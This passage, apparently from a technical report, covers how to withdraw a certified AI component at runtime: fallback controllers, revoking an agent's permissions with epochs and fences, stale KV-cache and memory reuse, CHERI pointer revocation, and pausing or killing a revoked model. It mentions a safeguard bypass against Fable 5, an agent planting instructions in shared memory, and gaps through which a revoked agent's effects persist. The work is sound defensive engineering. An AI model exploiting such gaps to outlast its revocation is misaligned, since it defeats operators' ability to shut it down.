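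They also prove that any checker must permit an action equally often in two situations it can't tell apart. Suppose the rover's laser can't distinguish a glass door from an open corridor. If the checker permits full speed in an open corridor 90% of the time, it will also permit it in front of a glass door 90% of the time. The designer can keep glass doors out of the area, limit the rover to speeds that are safe in both cases, or hand control to the fallback.

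Under these conditions, an operator could replace the component without making a new safety argument. Withdrawing its certificate would then have little effect on physical safety. The argument requires defining a safe action, which is feasible for a rover's speed but much harder for an email.

### Switching, filtering and shared control

Simplex replaces the component completely when it switches, while other designs let the component keep part of the control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the main alternatives.

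A safety filter changes each command as little as necessary. If the network outputs a command of 2 metres per second and the limit is 1.5, the filter sends 1.5. This interferes less than a full switch, but for many machines the filter must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every cycle. It may not finish in time, and sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints. Near the boundary, the filter can also turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors.

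Blending mixes the commands of both controllers:

*u* = (1 − *σ*) × *u*(component) + *σ* × *u*(safe).

The weight *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as danger approaches, but a mixture of two reasonable commands can be dangerous. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right by the same amount, mixing them equally sends the vehicle straight into it. Jäger and colleagues warn that such cancellation makes blending hard to prove safe.

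Neither method carries out a withdrawal by itself, because the component still influences the machine. Filtering can be useful for a short time if the component has to bring the machine to a state where the safe controller can take over. After that, the runtime should ignore the component's commands.

**Cooperation between the component and the safety layer.** In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid unnecessary stops by letting the AI component and the safety layer exchange information. Their safety layer for a self-driving car detects obstacles by laser, with a proof of which ones it will detect. In the new design, if the car's neural network misses an obstacle, the safety layer tells the driving system about it and allows one new plan instead of braking immediately. If that plan fails the safety check, the car brakes.

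The safety layer can also use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

| Simulated test | Network alone | Earlier design | Cooperative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Collided in all 10 runs | Stopped safely in all 10 | Stopped safely in all 10 |
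| Missed obstacle beside the lane | Finished all 10 runs | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

These runs tested only the use of lane information. Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a different simulator because their first driving model couldn't accept constraints. The car finished 29 of 39 runs in that simulator. They did not test the two together. All the obstacles were stationary, and the laser worked perfectly.

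Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane estimates preserves the earlier guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. The guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection, so it doesn't apply when lane detection fails too. They call the added risk in that case marginal, but their formula allows a large increase. Suppose both functions have failed, the lane fault has a 10% chance of misleading the planner directly and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and the obstacle fault has a 90% chance of misleading the planner directly. The chance of a dangerous plan is then 10% under the earlier design and about 51% under the cooperative one.

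Such a double failure is plausible because both outputs came from one neural network that used the same camera and laser data. If a certifier withdrew that network's certificate, the safety layer would also have to stop using the network's lane estimates and go back to braking for obstacles in any lane, so the car would stop more often.

Jäger and colleagues give the monitor a choice of fallback controllers. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. It has two safe controllers, a slower one that can recover from more positions and a faster one that usually returns to the path sooner. The monitor allows the main controller's command if at least one of the safe controllers could recover from the predicted result.

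Calculating the recoverable regions in advance took about 100 minutes for each controller on a laptop. The regions depend on how sharply the path bends, so the monitor combines the ones that match the path ahead. This makes the decision quick, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst in a 50-millisecond cycle.

In simulations that used the same equations as the calculation, predicting one cycle ahead was enough. The robot stayed within 0.98 metres of the path in 4,000 runs, even when a fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. With two fallbacks, the monitor let the main controller stray 0.44 metres on average before stepping in, compared with 0.39 and 0.41 metres with each fallback alone.

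The results were much worse on the real robot, where the wheels slip and the motors respond late. The table gives the robot's largest distance from circular paths, in metres.

| Prediction | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

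Only the longest prediction kept the robot within 1 metre in every configuration. With a half-second prediction, either fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but using both broke it in 3 of 43 interventions, when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback. An extra fallback also adds another switch that can go wrong.

Jäger and colleagues then tried an urban course with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, using both fallbacks and a prediction of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in all three runs and needed about one brief intervention per run. Three runs are too few to establish that 0.6 seconds is enough. The test on circles is more useful to an engineer who, like the pendulum's engineer, has to decide whether to omit the prediction.

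### Conservative paths for hosted services

Hosted services usually have no equations defining a recoverable region, but an operator can apply the same condition to unfinished work. Suppose an agent is moving appointments from an old calendar to a new one. If it deletes each appointment before copying it, and its certification is withdrawn between the two steps, the appointment is lost. If it copies first, checks the copy and then deletes the original, a simple program can finish or undo the move at any point. The operator should require agents to work in steps that the fallback can complete or reverse, and to record their progress outside their memory.

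The fallback could be an older model, a set of fixed rules, a person or a refusal. An older model can handle the widest range of requests, but it needs its own valid certificate. Fixed rules are easier to verify and suit narrow jobs, such as sending every suspicious payment to a queue. A person can handle unusual cases, but slowly. Refusal is the easiest to implement, and it is safe if the user can wait or go elsewhere, which may not be possible in an emergency department.

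Anthropic had to use the bluntest of these in June 2026, when it lost permission to offer Claude Fable 5 to some of its users. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, US export controls of 12 June required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Customers whose programs relied on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or stop running them.

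The suspension lasted 19 days, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks more cybersecurity requests. The service tells the user when it blocks a request and sends that request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a form of switching that applies only to blocked requests, while Fable 5 handles the rest.

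Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag some legitimate coding and debugging. BridgeMind, a group that runs benchmarks, claimed that after Fable 5's return its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and its refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4. It blamed frequent switches to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are even roughly right, many programmers were paying for Fable 5 but getting Opus 4.8. The notice to users is important because without it, a customer who had tested a program only with Fable 5 could unknowingly run an untested combination.

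### When the conservative path fails

**Untested fallbacks.** A conservative path that seldom runs can stop working without anyone noticing. Its passwords expire, its data format becomes outdated, or the staff who know how to run it leave. The operator can find such problems by using it for the real work for an hour at quiet times. Tests should also start from difficult states. Jäger and colleagues' robot would have passed a test based only on their equations. A pendulum test that always began with the pole upright would show little about recovery from a push.

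The switch needs testing too. A controller that has been idle may hold old measurements or correct for an error that built up while it was disconnected, which can produce a sudden, large first command. In a hosted service, the older model may be unable to use the newer model's notes or tool formats.

A fallback can be overloaded when it takes over the full workload. Suppose a model handles 2,000 insurance claims an hour and its fallback is a team of 20 people who each need three minutes per claim. The team can process 400 claims an hour, so the backlog grows by 1,600 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 12,800 claims are waiting, and the team would need another 32 hours to clear them even if no new claims arrived. An older model used as the fallback has the same problem if it normally serves a small share of the traffic and suddenly receives all of it.

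The operator can reserve capacity for the fallback or decide in advance which requests will wait. Reserved capacity is expensive because it sits idle most of the time. Lending it to low-priority work helps only if the fallback can reclaim it quickly. Demand is also hard to predict. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded access to Fable 5 in stages because interest was higher than expected and the company needed more computing capacity.

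**Shared faults.** The rover's network and its safe controller use the same laser scanner, so if the scanner misses a glass door, both receive the same wrong data. The car's safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' design avoids the weaknesses of neural obstacle detection but still depends on a working laser. Adding an independent sensor would help more than adding another controller that uses the same scanner.

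*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component report explicitly when data is missing or its uncertainty is too high, instead of passing on a result that may be wrong. A monitor could switch to the conservative path when it receives such a report. It can't rely on these reports alone, because a faulty component may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

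Two models from one developer may share training data and weaknesses, so malicious text that fools one may fool the other. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 may have a similar problem. The concerns about Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said its own tests showed that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. This supports the company's view that the technique revealed no unique ability in Fable 5, but it also means that sending a blocked request to Opus 4.8 keeps those vulnerabilities from the user only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request.

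### Return to service

The pendulum's network can regain control automatically because the problem was a temporary state of the machine. When a certifier has withdrawn a certificate, a steady pendulum is no evidence that the reason for the withdrawal no longer applies. The runtime should record the withdrawal in storage that survives a restart, and only a new decision by the certifier should clear it. The rover comes closer to this by requiring a person to acknowledge each safety stop, though the person needs to know more than that the rover has stopped.

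The evidence needed depends on why the certificate ended. If a document was missing, the certifier may need only that document. If the component caused an accident, the developer should reproduce the failure with the old version, explain it, and show that the new version doesn't fail under the same conditions. Like any update, the new version also has to repeat the ordinary tests and the shadow trial. Logs recorded on the conservative path can supply recent inputs for these tests.

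Anthropic reported that the new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. To support such a figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts, all blocked, and the result would apply only to that technique. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts at one technique are rarely independent, so the real chance could be much lower, but a tester should measure success over a long series of attempts as well as for single ones.

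The US government's decision to lift the export controls on 30 June was separate from this evidence. An operator needs both permission to resume and evidence that the component is safe to run, and either can come first. Anthropic also limited subscribers at first to half of their weekly usage for Fable 5. A gradual return can limit the harm if the repair has failed, but Anthropic attributed its staged rollout to demand and computing capacity, so the limits on Fable 5 are not evidence of a safety trial.

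An operator that uses a gradual return as a safety measure can follow the same steps as for a first promotion. It should set the conditions for each step beforehand and send the component back to the conservative path after any unexplained safety stop. The first handover should take place well inside the recoverable region. The operator also has to keep the conservative path's staff and computing capacity in place until the trial ends, because a component that has just returned is more likely than most to need that path again.

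## Ending leftover authority and releasing resources

Suppose a certifier withdraws a hotel-booking agent's certificate after the agent has reserved a room and queued a message to confirm it. The runtime cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement. The issuer revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. But the message is still in the queue, so a minute later a worker program on another machine picks it up, confirms the room and charges the customer.

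Zhu and Wang describe a failure of this kind in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Their argument is untested, but each step in it is ordinary system behaviour. In MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, cancelling a remote task is a request that the remote system may fail to carry out. Revoking a token blocks its next use, but a service that has already accepted a job may never check the token again. When a process exits, the jobs it sent elsewhere keep running.

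The operator needs quiescence, the condition in which a retired permission can cause no further effect, without stopping work under other permissions. Stopping everything the agent ever started might also stop work that someone else has a right to, because a worker may serve other agents too.

### Retiring a permission and fencing its effects

Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each original permission an epoch number. If the hotel agent's permission is in epoch 7, the withdrawal works as follows.

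1. The issuer retires epoch 7 in a durable ledger and moves on to epoch 8. Nobody can then issue, delegate or enlarge a permission under epoch 7. The same ledger entry fixes which services the shutdown covers and which messages were already on their way.
2. Each service where an effect can happen installs a fence, a check that refuses work issued under epoch 7.
3. Each service lists the tasks, tokens, timers and reservations it still holds under epoch 7. It closes each one or moves it to another valid permission.
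4. A coordinator matches every message from step 1 to one outcome. Either a named task accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports into a verdict.

The fences take effect slightly after the ledger entry, so a service can still accept a booking in between. If it does, it has to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the booking before its fence was in place. Each service orders only its own events, so the protocol never has to compare clocks between machines.

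Step 4 is needed because every service can correctly report that it holds no work while a message is still travelling between two of them. For example, the hotel service might check its outgoing messages just before sending one, and the payment service might check its incoming messages just before that one arrives. The coordinator tracks each message by its own identifier instead of just counting messages, because the totals would still match if one message got lost and another arrived twice.

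If either permission A or permission B is enough to run a job, a job running under A can continue under B after A ends. The system has to authorise the same job afresh under B and switch it over in a single step. Otherwise, someone could keep using a retired permission by relabelling its work. If the job needs both permissions, it ends when A ends.

The verdict is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". Evidence of a live task makes it "not quiescent", even if other evidence is missing. Without such evidence, the verdict is "indeterminate" if a service hasn't answered. It stays "indeterminate" permanently if a service offers no fence, no way to query its state and no enforced expiry. No verifier could resolve this, because such a service can look exactly the same from outside whether or not it has a late booking pending.

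Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly reports quiescence if nine assumptions hold, including that the list of services is complete and that the fences can't be bypassed. They also tested the mechanism with a worker program that had scheduled an effect before the controller intervened.

| Controller's action | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
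| Cancelled it and retired the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled it, retired the epoch and fenced the service | 2 | Refused in both |
| Same, then restarted from the saved ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Same, with a process that had opened the ledger before the withdrawal | 1 | Refused |

In the first three rows, the worker acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the effect, so the difference in outcomes came from the fence. These runs were part of a set of 17 cases, which all came out as intended. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records. Everything ran on one machine with a local ledger, and the "effects" were entries in a file. The tests are good evidence that the logic works, but they don't show that a real hotel or payment company would install such a fence.

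The protocol also covers only registered services, so it would have missed the route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face. Quiescence doesn't undo past effects. If the payment service charged the customer before its fence took effect, the charge stands, and a refund is a new transaction that needs its own permission.

### Cached state after an interrupted request

A fence blocks a revoked component's effects, but the component can leave behind data that other programs read. Language-model servers keep a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. When two customers' prompts begin with the same instructions, the server can reuse the cached results for those instructions.

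Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested what happens when such a cache is only partly loaded. They used vLLM, an open-source model server, with LMCache, which stores the cache outside the GPU. Two tenants, ALPHA and BETA, sent requests that began with the same 256 tokens. The load for ALPHA's request stopped after 128 tokens. vLLM recorded the failure, but its index still listed all 256 tokens as available, so BETA's request used them all, including 128 that the server had never written.

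In all 10 runs, BETA's model then generated a tool call that named ALPHA's account instead of BETA's. Each call was correctly formatted, so it would have passed a format check. The calls were not executed. BETA's model named the correct account in all 10 runs without the fault and in all 10 runs with the researchers' repair.

ALPHA's private value appeared in none of the 71 outputs that Zhang and colleagues examined, so the experiment doesn't show a theft of data. The wrong name may have come from a list of tenants in the shared instructions. A backend that takes the tenant's identity from the login and ignores the name in the model's output would not have acted on ALPHA's account. Still, the fault doesn't need a hardware failure or special access, because a customer can interrupt a load by cancelling a request.

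In a related set of tests, whether the later request was corrupted depended on the server's failure policy. Under the "fail" policy, which ends the interrupted request with an error, the later request was clean in all 30 runs. Under "recompute", which tries to continue the interrupted request, the later output was corrupted in all 20 runs without the new repair. These figures leave out 25 launches in which ALPHA's request never finished.

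vLLM had two faults that combined under "recompute". It left the unwritten tokens in its index, and it moved its own position counter back from 288 to 128 without changing the GPU's copy, so the GPU worked 160 positions too far ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested a repair for each fault, with 10 runs per row.

| Repair | Unwritten tokens reused | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | Wrong |
| Clean the index | 0 | Wrong |
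| Correct the GPU's position | 128 | Correct |
| Both | 0 | Correct |

The third row shows that checking the next answer is not a reliable way to test a shutdown, since the output was right even though half of the shared cache had never been written. The check can also give a false alarm. A run with no fault and an identical cache produced different text from its 30th token onwards because processing requests in batches caused small rounding differences.

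Zhang and colleagues compared their repair with an earlier patch that a contributor had proposed to vLLM but that was never merged. They tested seven fault conditions using vLLM's real scheduler with simulated storage and GPU results. Unmodified vLLM handled none of the seven correctly, the patch handled two, and the repair handled all seven. In three of the patch's five failures, the scheduler had set the interrupted request aside before the failure report arrived, and the patch didn't look for it there. In the other two, the server had already given the memory block to another request, so the late report damaged that request instead. The repair avoids this by numbering each allocation and ignoring reports that carry an old number.

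Zhang and colleagues studied cancellation and rollback but did not test certificate withdrawal. Applying their results to revocation is an inference, though a fairly strong one, because an operator who withdraws a model usually has to cancel many requests at once, including some in the middle of a load.

A program that relies on cached data or a permission should confirm that it is valid at the moment of use, because an earlier status such as "cancelled" or "approved" may be out of date. This missing check has been called *consumer-time validity*.

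### What to do with a revoked component's outputs

Deleting everything a revoked component produced can also remove information worth keeping, as one of Zhang and colleagues' smaller tests illustrates. They used a chat program built on the ChatGLM2 model, in which deleting a turn removed it from the visible conversation but left it in the model's cache. Clearing the whole cache removed the deleted turn, but the model also lost the rest of the conversation. In all six conditions tested, rebuilding the cache from the remaining text removed the deleted turn and kept the rest.

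They found a similar problem in Google's Agent Development Kit. When a user rewound a session, the program that copied conversations into long-term memory still read the full log, and it exported removed turns in six of nine histories. Filtering the log fixed this, but turns copied to long-term memory before the rewind stayed there until someone deleted them separately.

An operator can prepare for a withdrawal by recording which component version produced each cache entry, summary and file. The key-value cache is the easiest to deal with afterwards. Another model generally can't use it, so the server can discard it and recompute what the fallback needs. Written notes are more dangerous because any model can read them. If an attacker controlled the revoked agent, the agent may have left instructions in shared memory that its replacement will follow.

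How much of the component's past output to set aside depends on why its certification was withdrawn. If the only problem is a missing document, there is little reason to discard a month of correct summaries. After tampering, the operator should set aside everything the component has produced since the earliest date the tampering is likely to have begun, and let other components use it only after a review. The log should also record which later outputs drew on those items, since a summary of a poisoned summary may repeat its content.

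An approved write can also be out of date by the time it runs. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, one session asked to write to a file, and another session changed the file before the request was approved. After the approval, the system overwrote the newer version. Nobody had revoked the approval, so a fence that checks only for retired permissions would have let the write through. The same could happen after a handover if the conservative path updates a file while an older approved write is still queued.

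The solution is to attach the file's revision number to the approval and compare it with the current one. In 300 constructed cases, this blocked all 160 conflicting writes and allowed all 140 valid ones. The comparison and the write must be one indivisible step, or the file could change between them.

### Releasing memory in the right order

Once the component can no longer affect its own machine, the runtime can take back its memory. Suppose the component held physical page 9F from the earlier example of address translation.

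1. The runtime stops sending work to devices that use the page, and waits for running jobs and copies to finish. If a device doesn't finish, the runtime resets it.
2. It removes the page from the component's page tables and from the IOMMU's table for devices.
3. It tells every processor core, the IOMMU and any device with its own cache to discard saved translations for the page, and waits for each to confirm.
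4. It overwrites the contents.
5. It gives the page to another program.

Step 3 is easy to forget because the tables already look correct. Processors keep recent translations in a small cache to avoid reading the tables on every access. If one core still holds the translation from 21 to 9F, any of the component's code still running on that core can reach the page after its mapping has been removed from the tables. If the page now holds another program's keys, the component can read them.

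If the system reuses page 9F before step 1 finishes, a network card that is still storing a packet there will overwrite the new owner's data. On the rover, that could be the safe controller's distance readings. Clearing the page too early is useless, because the card can fill it with private data again.

Some systems depart from this order for speed. Linux has a "lazy" IOMMU mode that postpones step 3 for devices and batches it across many pages, which weakens isolation, according to its documentation. An operator who runs revocable components should choose the strict mode, or at least force the postponed work to finish before reusing a page.

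Zhang and colleagues propose a similar order for a model server's cache, with separate steps for cancelling, settling and retiring. After a cancellation, the server publishes no new cache entries but keeps its ownership records so it can match late failure reports to the right request. Once those reports are in, it waits for every read in progress to finish before reusing the cache blocks. Allocation numbers prevent a late report from affecting a block's new owner, but they can't stop a read that has already begun. Zhang and colleagues derived this order by analysis and didn't test it.

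### Revoking pointers on CHERI

Removing a page affects everything on it, including the data of an agent that shares the page with a revoked plug-in. CHERI's capabilities can separate the two, but CHERI has no built-in way to take a capability back, because a program can copy it anywhere in its memory and no central list records the copies.

CheriBSD, an operating system for CHERI, uses a system called Cornucopia Reloaded to disable leftover capabilities to freed memory. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When a program frees memory, the allocator quarantines it and marks it in a bitmap. Once the quarantine is large enough, the system sweeps through the program's memory and disables every capability that points to a quarantined area. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the sweep hasn't reached, the processor blocks the load until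 the system has checked that page. The allocator can't reuse memory freed during a sweep until another complete sweep has finished.

Stale capabilities remain usable until the sweep finishes (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026, *CHERI-D*). The memory is not reallocated before then, so they cannot expose a new owner's data. But a revoked plug-in can keep reading its old data, because a sweep typically starts only when quarantined memory reaches 25% of the heap. In a program that frees little memory, that might take hours. The runtime should therefore start a sweep itself after a withdrawal.

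Several designs from 2026 avoid the wait by checking on every access whether the memory is still allocated to the pointer's owner. PICASSO gives each allocation an identifier and keeps a table with one validity bit for each identifier. When the program frees the memory, the allocator changes that bit, and every copy of the pointer immediately stops working. CHERI-D stores an eight-bit number next to each object and a matching number in each pointer, and it changes the object's number when the program frees the object.

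*FRESCO*, by Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues (2026), extends PICASSO's approach to the stack, where a function keeps its temporary data. Pointers to that data stop working as soon as the function returns. *PoisonCap*, by Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026), writes a special value into freed memory so that the processor blocks access to it. It still uses sweeps before reusing the memory.

These checks can fail on machines with several cores, where each core keeps a private copy of recent identifiers to save time. Wang, Woodruff and Moore (2026) warn in *CHERI-D Reincarnate* that one core can change an object's identifier while another still holds the old one, so a revoked pointer may keep working on the second core. They report that PICASSO and the original CHERI-D were tested on only one core. Their design removes outdated copies automatically, much as a processor keeps its ordinary caches consistent.

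| Design | When a stale pointer stops working | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PICASSO | When the program frees the memory | About 5% on the SPEC processor benchmark; 3–8% on database and network tests |
| FRESCO | When the program frees the memory or the function returns | About 4% on SPEC; 10–14% on the SQLite and PostgreSQL databases |
| CHERI-D Reincarnate | When the program frees the memory | 1.7% on SPEC; 0.7% on SQLite |
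| PoisonCap | When the program frees the memory | None beyond a version of Cornucopia that also clears memory |

The percentages come from different prototypes, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Some programs also do much worse than the averages. According to Gülmez and colleagues, one SPEC program that frequently allocates memory ran 38% slower under PICASSO and used about 80% more memory. CHERI-D Reincarnate, which is still a draft, needed no sweeps on a SQLite test that required 267 sweeps under Cornucopia Reloaded.

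The designers built these systems to catch programming errors, so using them to withdraw a component goes beyond their original purpose. They work well for memory that belonged only to the plug-in. But if the agent has given the plug-in a pointer to data that the agent still uses, both pointers carry the same identifier, and revoking one revokes the other. To revoke only the plug-in's access, the agent would have to copy the data elsewhere and free the original. It is simpler to give the plug-in its own copy from the start.

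### Clearing what remains

Memory keeps its old contents after the last pointer to it is gone. On a CHERI system that uses quarantine, an allocator may need to clear memory twice. Clearing it when the program frees it prevents stale pointers from revealing the old data, and clearing it again before reuse ensures that the next owner gets empty memory. Wang and colleagues note that some research allocators for CHERI did neither, probably to save time, and left usable capabilities where other code could find them.

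GPUs have had similar leaks. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear a small, fast working memory between programs. On one AMD card, a program could recover about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran another program's code. This added up to about 181 megabytes for one question to a 7-billion-parameter language model, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The researchers didn't find the leak on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the affected manufacturers have fixed some of their devices.

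Data can also leak through the GPU's main memory. vLLM reserves most of this memory at the start and divides it among requests itself. Because the driver is dealing with a single program, any clearing it does between programs doesn't happen between customers. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the basic allocation function also doesn't clear the memory it returns. The server therefore has to overwrite the blocks itself. At about 2 terabytes per second, the memory speed of a large A100, overwriting all 80 gigabytes takes only about 40 milliseconds.

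A component in a secure enclave needs the same care when the enclave closes. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) protects a neural network on a cheap microcontroller with Arm's TrustZone, which divides memory into secure and ordinary regions. It runs the network in a third region that ordinary software can't read and that has fewer rights than the secure one. The protection adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time.

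On such a chip, trusted code can relabel a region from secure to ordinary while the device is running. Anything still in the region then becomes readable, so the trusted code has to clear the weights, inputs and intermediate results first. The chip has no page tables, so there are no mappings to remove or cached translations to discard, and the trusted code only has to stop device copies, clear the region and relabel it, in that order. A copy of the model may also remain in flash storage, which survives a restart, so the operator has to erase that copy or destroy the key that decrypts it.

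### Killing the component or keeping it for investigation

Killing a revoked component is the quickest way to free its memory and processor time. It also closes any covert channel the component was using. But killing it destroys its working memory, which may be the only record of what it was doing. The certifier may later need that record to decide whether a new version has the same fault.

The runtime can instead pause the component, copy its state to storage and then kill it. For a large model, most of the memory doesn't need copying, because the weights are the same as in the signed file, and a digest can confirm this. The changing parts are the conversation, the scratch files and the key-value cache. Consider a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each of which stores keys and values for eight groups of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. The cache then takes

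2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

or about 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. The cache can usually be recomputed from the text, so investigators need it mainly if they suspect that the cache itself was corrupted.

Pausing has risks too, because a paused component keeps any locks it holds. The saved copy may contain customers' data and working passwords, so the operator should encrypt it, limit who can open it and set a date for deleting it.

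Investigators sometimes want to keep the component running to see what it does next. This is reasonable on a separate machine with invented data, no credentials and no network access. On the live machine, the component could still damage evidence or leak information through timing, and investigators would learn little that they couldn't learn from a copy. The case for killing it quickly is strongest when an attacker may control it or when the conservative path needs its memory. Good logs make the choice easier because investigators can review them after the component is gone, as Anthropic did with its old test runs.

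### From notice to reuse

The following illustrative timeline returns to the hotel agent. It assumes that the agent has its own GPU, a broker handles all its outside requests, and the runtime has registered every service the agent uses.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The runtime receives the notice, checks its signature and records the withdrawal in permanent storage |
| 0.1 s | The issuer retires epoch 7, so nobody can delegate the agent's permission any further |
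| 0.2 s | The payment service, which has no fence yet, accepts one last charge |
| 0.3 s | The broker and the payment service confirm their fences |
| 0.4 s | The worker picks up the queued confirmation, and the broker refuses to send it |
| 0.5 s | A simpler booking program takes over new requests |
| 1 s | The runtime pauses the agent and sends no more work to its GPU |
| 2 s | The last GPU job finishes, and the runtime starts saving the agent's changing state |
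| 6 s | The runtime finishes the copy and ends the process |
| 6.1 s | The runtime removes the memory mappings, and every core and device confirms that it has discarded its saved translations |
| 6.2 s | The runtime overwrites the processor and GPU memory |
| 6.3 s | Another program receives the memory |

On a moving machine, the conservative path would have to take over at the start, before the runtime contacted any outside service.

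At 6.3 seconds, the hotel's system still holds the room and hasn't answered a query about it, so the verdict on the agent's permission is "indeterminate". The agent's memory is already in use elsewhere, which is safe because the runtime keeps the list of outstanding messages and reservations outside that memory. If the hotel enforces a 15-minute limit on unconfirmed rooms, the reservation will lapse, and the verifier can then report quiescence. Somebody still has to decide whether to refund the charge made at 0.2 seconds.
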